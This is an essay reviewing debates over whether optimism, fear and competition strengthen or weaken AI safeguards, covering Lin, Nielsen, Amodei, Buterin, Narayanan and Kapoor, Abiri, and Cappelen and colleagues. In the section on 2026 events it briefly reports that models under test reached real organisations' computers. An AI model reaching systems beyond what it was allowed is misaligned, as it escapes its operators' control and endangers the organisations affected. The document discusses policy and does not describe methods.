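Some of the optimism officials hear may not be sincere. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) explains why American military organisations tend to overstate what a new weapon will do. Programmes compete for the same budget, and one that loses funding early can never be shown to work. A manager who is frank about problems may therefore lose the money to a rival who isn't. Lin calls the result strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of forecasts to win approval or funding.

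The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, an electromagnetic cannon that supporters had described as revolutionary, and cancelled it in 2021. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the goal of a shield against nuclear missiles was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problem. The government spent tens of billions of dollars on the programme, which led to no deployed defensive weapon. Weinberger may have believed what he said. Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager is misleading them or has been persuaded by wishful thinking, and that the effect on the institution may be the same.

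Lin finds similar language about AI. Newer defence companies say they can improve software in weeks, and senior officials have compared AI with the nuclear arms race and the Industrial Revolution. The results so far are mixed. An air force system that predicts mechanical failures monitors more than 3,000 aircraft. But when testers showed an experimental target-recognition program several missiles from an unfamiliar angle, it was right only about 25% of the time and reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

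These claims are about usefulness, not about whether anyone will use a weapon responsibly, but they could still weaken safeguards by exaggerating the harm of a delay. In the example above, if AI medicine would really save 50,000 lives a year instead of a million, a six-month delay would lead to 25,000 deaths, and even the person who expected the tests to save only 100,000 lives should accept them. Exaggeration can also have the opposite effect, because a company that advertises an enormously powerful model may frighten regulators as well as impress investors.

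Lin thinks people tend to expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Officials doubted GPS in the 1970s, for example, and it is now part of nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft. He recommends independent reviews and investment in stages, not pessimism. His examples cannot show how common exaggeration is, since he chose several of them because the promises failed. A fairer test would collect the forecasts every programme's backers made when they sought funding, then compare them with the results and with forecasts by people who had nothing to gain.

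### Optimism as a reason for safeguards

Nielsen, a scientist who once worked on AI, rejects the choice between cheering AI on and despairing of it. He calls it foolish optimism to stay hopeful by denying the danger, like a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. A wise optimist, in his view, accepts that the danger is real and works to overcome it by speeding up safety along with the technology.

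Nielsen expects great benefits from technology even though he assumes that someone will try to misuse it. His main fear is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple set of instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He expects very advanced AI to speed up the discovery of such recipes. Making AI obedient would not solve this, because an obedient system could serve a doomsday cult.

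Expecting great benefits can be a reason for caution if a disaster would destroy them. Suppose AI medicine would save a million lives a year, and a disaster would set it back by 50 years, perhaps because frightened governments banned it. The setback would lead to 50 million deaths, on top of anyone the disaster killed directly. A rule that delayed AI medicine by six months would lead to 500,000 deaths, but if it lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it would prevent as many on average. If AI medicine saved two million lives a year instead, both figures would double and still be equal. Larger benefits favour speed only to the extent that they would survive a disaster.

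Amodei made a related argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about how much good AI could do in medicine, economic development and other fields. He thought market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, but people's choices could greatly change the risks. Someone who wants the benefits should therefore work on the risks. By 2026 he was arguing for control over the pace of development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

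Amodei's two essays are good evidence that optimism about benefits and support for safeguards can coexist. They are weaker evidence that one produces the other, because AI became much more capable between them and Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI. Nielsen doubts that a chief executive's good intentions will decide the outcome, because he expects the fastest-growing companies to dominate and to support safety only where it helps them grow. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause while competitors moved ahead fits that prediction, but its decision to move product engineers to security work fits it less well.

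Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called *My Techno-Optimism*. He agreed that technology had done immense good but thought its direction mattered as well as its speed, and did not trust the pursuit of profit to choose the right direction. His argument was:

1. Some technologies help people defend themselves more than they help attackers. Vaccines, air filters and secure software are examples.
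2. The market will not supply enough of them without deliberate effort.
3. People who want a good future should therefore speed up defensive technology in particular.

Buterin's plan suits people who distrust both criminals and governments, since an air filter protects a room whoever is in power. Von Neumann, however, doubted that anyone can separate useful techniques from harmful ones. Software that helps engineers find and repair flaws also helps attackers find where to break in. Nielsen adds that some dangers may have no practical defence, in which case the only protection is not to develop the technology. Buterin himself, while still an optimist, suggested in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

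Experiments can test whether a technology favours defenders. Researchers could give the same AI model to a team attacking a computer network and a team protecting it, then measure whether successful attacks became more or less common. The answer may change with each new model, and a result about computer networks would be weak evidence about biological viruses.

The claim that optimism motivates people to build safeguards has less support. Nielsen admires the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, but he says that the worse people expected the threat to be, the better they responded. In those cases, fear of the harm seems to have been the main motive, though people also had to believe that a treaty could succeed.

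Officials who accept that a threat exists can still find it hard to agree on its size. Nielsen considers a tax on dangerous AI, which would make developers pay for risks to others. He notes that US government estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide were about $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Carbon emissions can at least be measured, whereas the danger of an AI model may stay hidden until someone misuses it. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore both support the tax and still disagree enormously about the rate.

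### When fear leads to worse safeguards

Some critics think the greater danger comes from expecting catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. They argue that fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence leads to bad policy:

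1. People who fear superintelligence want to limit who can have powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing model weights.
2. These limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling.
3. To the extent that they work, they leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies.
4. Concentration makes society more fragile. If thousands of products use the same model, a flaw in it affects them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
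5. Treating AI as a coming catastrophe therefore makes people less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence that AI will be used well. They worry about terrorists, and more often about companies and governments that use AI to exploit people. They also doubt that a model can reliably refuse to help with misuse, because it often lacks the context to recognise harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. They would rely mainly on other defences, such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders of biological materials.

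They also do not oppose regulation in general, though they accept oversight much more readily than restriction. They favour rules on transparency, reporting of AI failures and whistleblower protection, and call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. For instance, after the FAA set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. This example weakens the case that rules slow AI down, since some rules make people more willing to adopt a new product.

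Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction depends heavily on whether AI is a normal technology. They acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly would strengthen society if it is, but could make a superintelligence harder to control if it is not. Wider access also makes it more likely that someone will misuse a model, even if nearly all users behave well. They could reply that better defences would make each misuse less harmful, which is true for a fraudulent email but less certain for a new virus.

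Events in 2026 partly supported both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. But the models that reached real organisations' computers that year did so while companies were testing them. On the other hand, the Commerce Department's sudden restriction on Fable 5 cut off every user, although many cybersecurity leaders thought other available models were just as dangerous. A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would count both the attacks a restriction prevented and the flaws that went unrepaired because defenders lost access.

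Fear of a rival differs from fear of the technology and can have the opposite effect on policy. The argument is that leaders who expect an enemy to misuse AI will rush to get it first and skip safeguards that take time. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states take known risks for this reason. In this case, too little confidence in good use weakens safeguards, at least when the distrusted user is a competitor whom nobody can inspect or stop.

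Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that fear of rivals will lead countries to neglect accidents. They argue that a country which deploys unsafe AI mostly harms its own people, so it has reason to regulate AI regardless of what other countries do. They compare nuclear weapons, which led to an arms race, with nuclear power, which they say did not. But fear of falling behind other countries hurried the American reactor programme in the 1950s, although most of the danger fell on Americans. Rivalry can evidently affect civilian safety too, even if it is weaker than in an arms race.

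Fear might also do damage by making people give up. Nielsen describes a period of deep pessimism about his own work and warns of a "despondency trap". The argument assumes that people who expect disaster come to think nothing can prevent it, and that they then stop trying. Tannenbaum and colleagues' research on fear appeals gives it only limited support. Reassurance made frightening messages work better, but the messages did not backfire without it. Nielsen's own fears led him to consider becoming an anti-AI activist, and then to write a long essay about solutions. Researchers could test the argument by telling all participants about the same danger, describing a workable remedy to only half of them, and recording who contacts a legislator.

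### Competition and interests

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, places the cause of weak safeguards mainly in competition and in the interests that benefit from talking about it. Abiri's target is the argument that a country should give up AI safety rules for the sake of national security. He identifies three assumptions that it needs:

- Developing AI faster produces a lasting lead.
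- Safety rules slow development considerably.
- The lead adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

He thinks all three are false. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gave up its safeguards for such a lead would soon lose the lead but still face the danger. Against the second, he reports that some companies find clear rules helpful because the rules reduce uncertainty. Against the third, he argues that deregulation would make it easier for enemies to spread propaganda and for small groups to develop biological weapons.

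Abiri says the argument is popular despite its weakness because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company that would save money by avoiding a rule has reason to repeat such warnings whether or not its managers are optimistic about AI.

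Defenders of speed can answer that a short lead may still matter. A few months with the best hacking model could be enough for a country to break into an enemy's networks, or to repair its own before the enemy has a similar model. Models with similar average test scores can also differ greatly in one dangerous ability. Whether the first assumption holds therefore depends on how long a particular advantage lasts and what a country could do with it in that time.

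Weak rules are not always in a company's interest. Aviation companies in the 1920s asked for regulation because careless competitors could ruin them, and DNA suppliers have done so today for the same reason. Companies' interests alone also cannot explain why the public and officials accept their arguments. Abiri says that the public is primed to see competition everywhere, so even his account depends partly on what people believe. In his account, people believe that a rival is about to win, which is different from being confident that AI will be used well.

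A survey experiment could separate the effect of confidence in AI developers from the effect of competition with China. Researchers would tell some people that China had verifiably slowed its AI development and others that it had not. Within each group, they would describe American developers as trustworthy to half the people and as careless to the rest. If support for safety rules depended mostly on what people were told about China, competition would be the better explanation. Running the same experiment on legislators and company managers would be more informative but much harder.

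### Whether safety measures make AI more dangerous

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that successful safety measures may do harm. They imagine a rock climber four feet above the ground who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

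They then apply the same reasoning to AI. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will eventually fail.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI keeps improving.
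4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. The argument does not apply to ordinary precautions such as locking a door, because locks don't make burglars more dangerous.

Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people and that this number doubles every year. Without safety measures, AI fails after one year and kills 20,000. With them, it fails after six years and kills 640,000, or 32 times as many. Measures that might prevent the failure altogether would lower expected deaths only if the chance of a failure in the sixth year were below about 3%. When AI's power grows this quickly, safety has to be almost perfect, which is why the argument's conclusion is so hard to avoid.

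Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways to resist the conclusion. One, which they call optimism, holds that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They think this is unlikely because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. They add that even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause failure.

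Another reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage when AI fails, as a net would for a falling climber. If mitigation works, a more powerful AI need not cause a worse disaster, and the second premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and that nothing can undo a death. They concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent a fall and soften it, and that climbing with them could be a great idea.

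The third reply, holism, is that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but saving the village is still right because fewer people die in total. A holist might also hope to learn from a failure, or think AI's benefits outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the lessons may come too slowly, the benefits are highly uncertain, and, unlike in the example, nobody knows which AI disasters are unavoidable.

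The village example shows a gap in the case against AI safety. Leaving out safety measures prevents a larger disaster only if an early failure stops or greatly slows development. If companies repair the fault and carry on, people suffer both the early failure and the later one. There is only weak evidence so far about whether an early failure would have that effect. Anthropic's pauses after the incidents of 2026 lasted weeks at most, but those incidents were far less serious than a failure that kills 10,000 people, which might lead governments to stop development for years.

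Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. Nielsen similarly worries that research on making AI follow its users' intentions also makes it more attractive to customers. The relevant confidence is in the safeguards, and investors can have it without thinking well of the people who use AI. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether investment rises, or companies release models sooner, after a safety measure succeeds. Faster releases would not always be a bad sign, since a company might have been waiting for that measure.

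Even if the argument is sound, it does little to support having fewer rules. If making AI safer is a mistake, the obvious alternative is to stop developing it. The possible policies that Cappelen and colleagues mention include a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on computer hardware.
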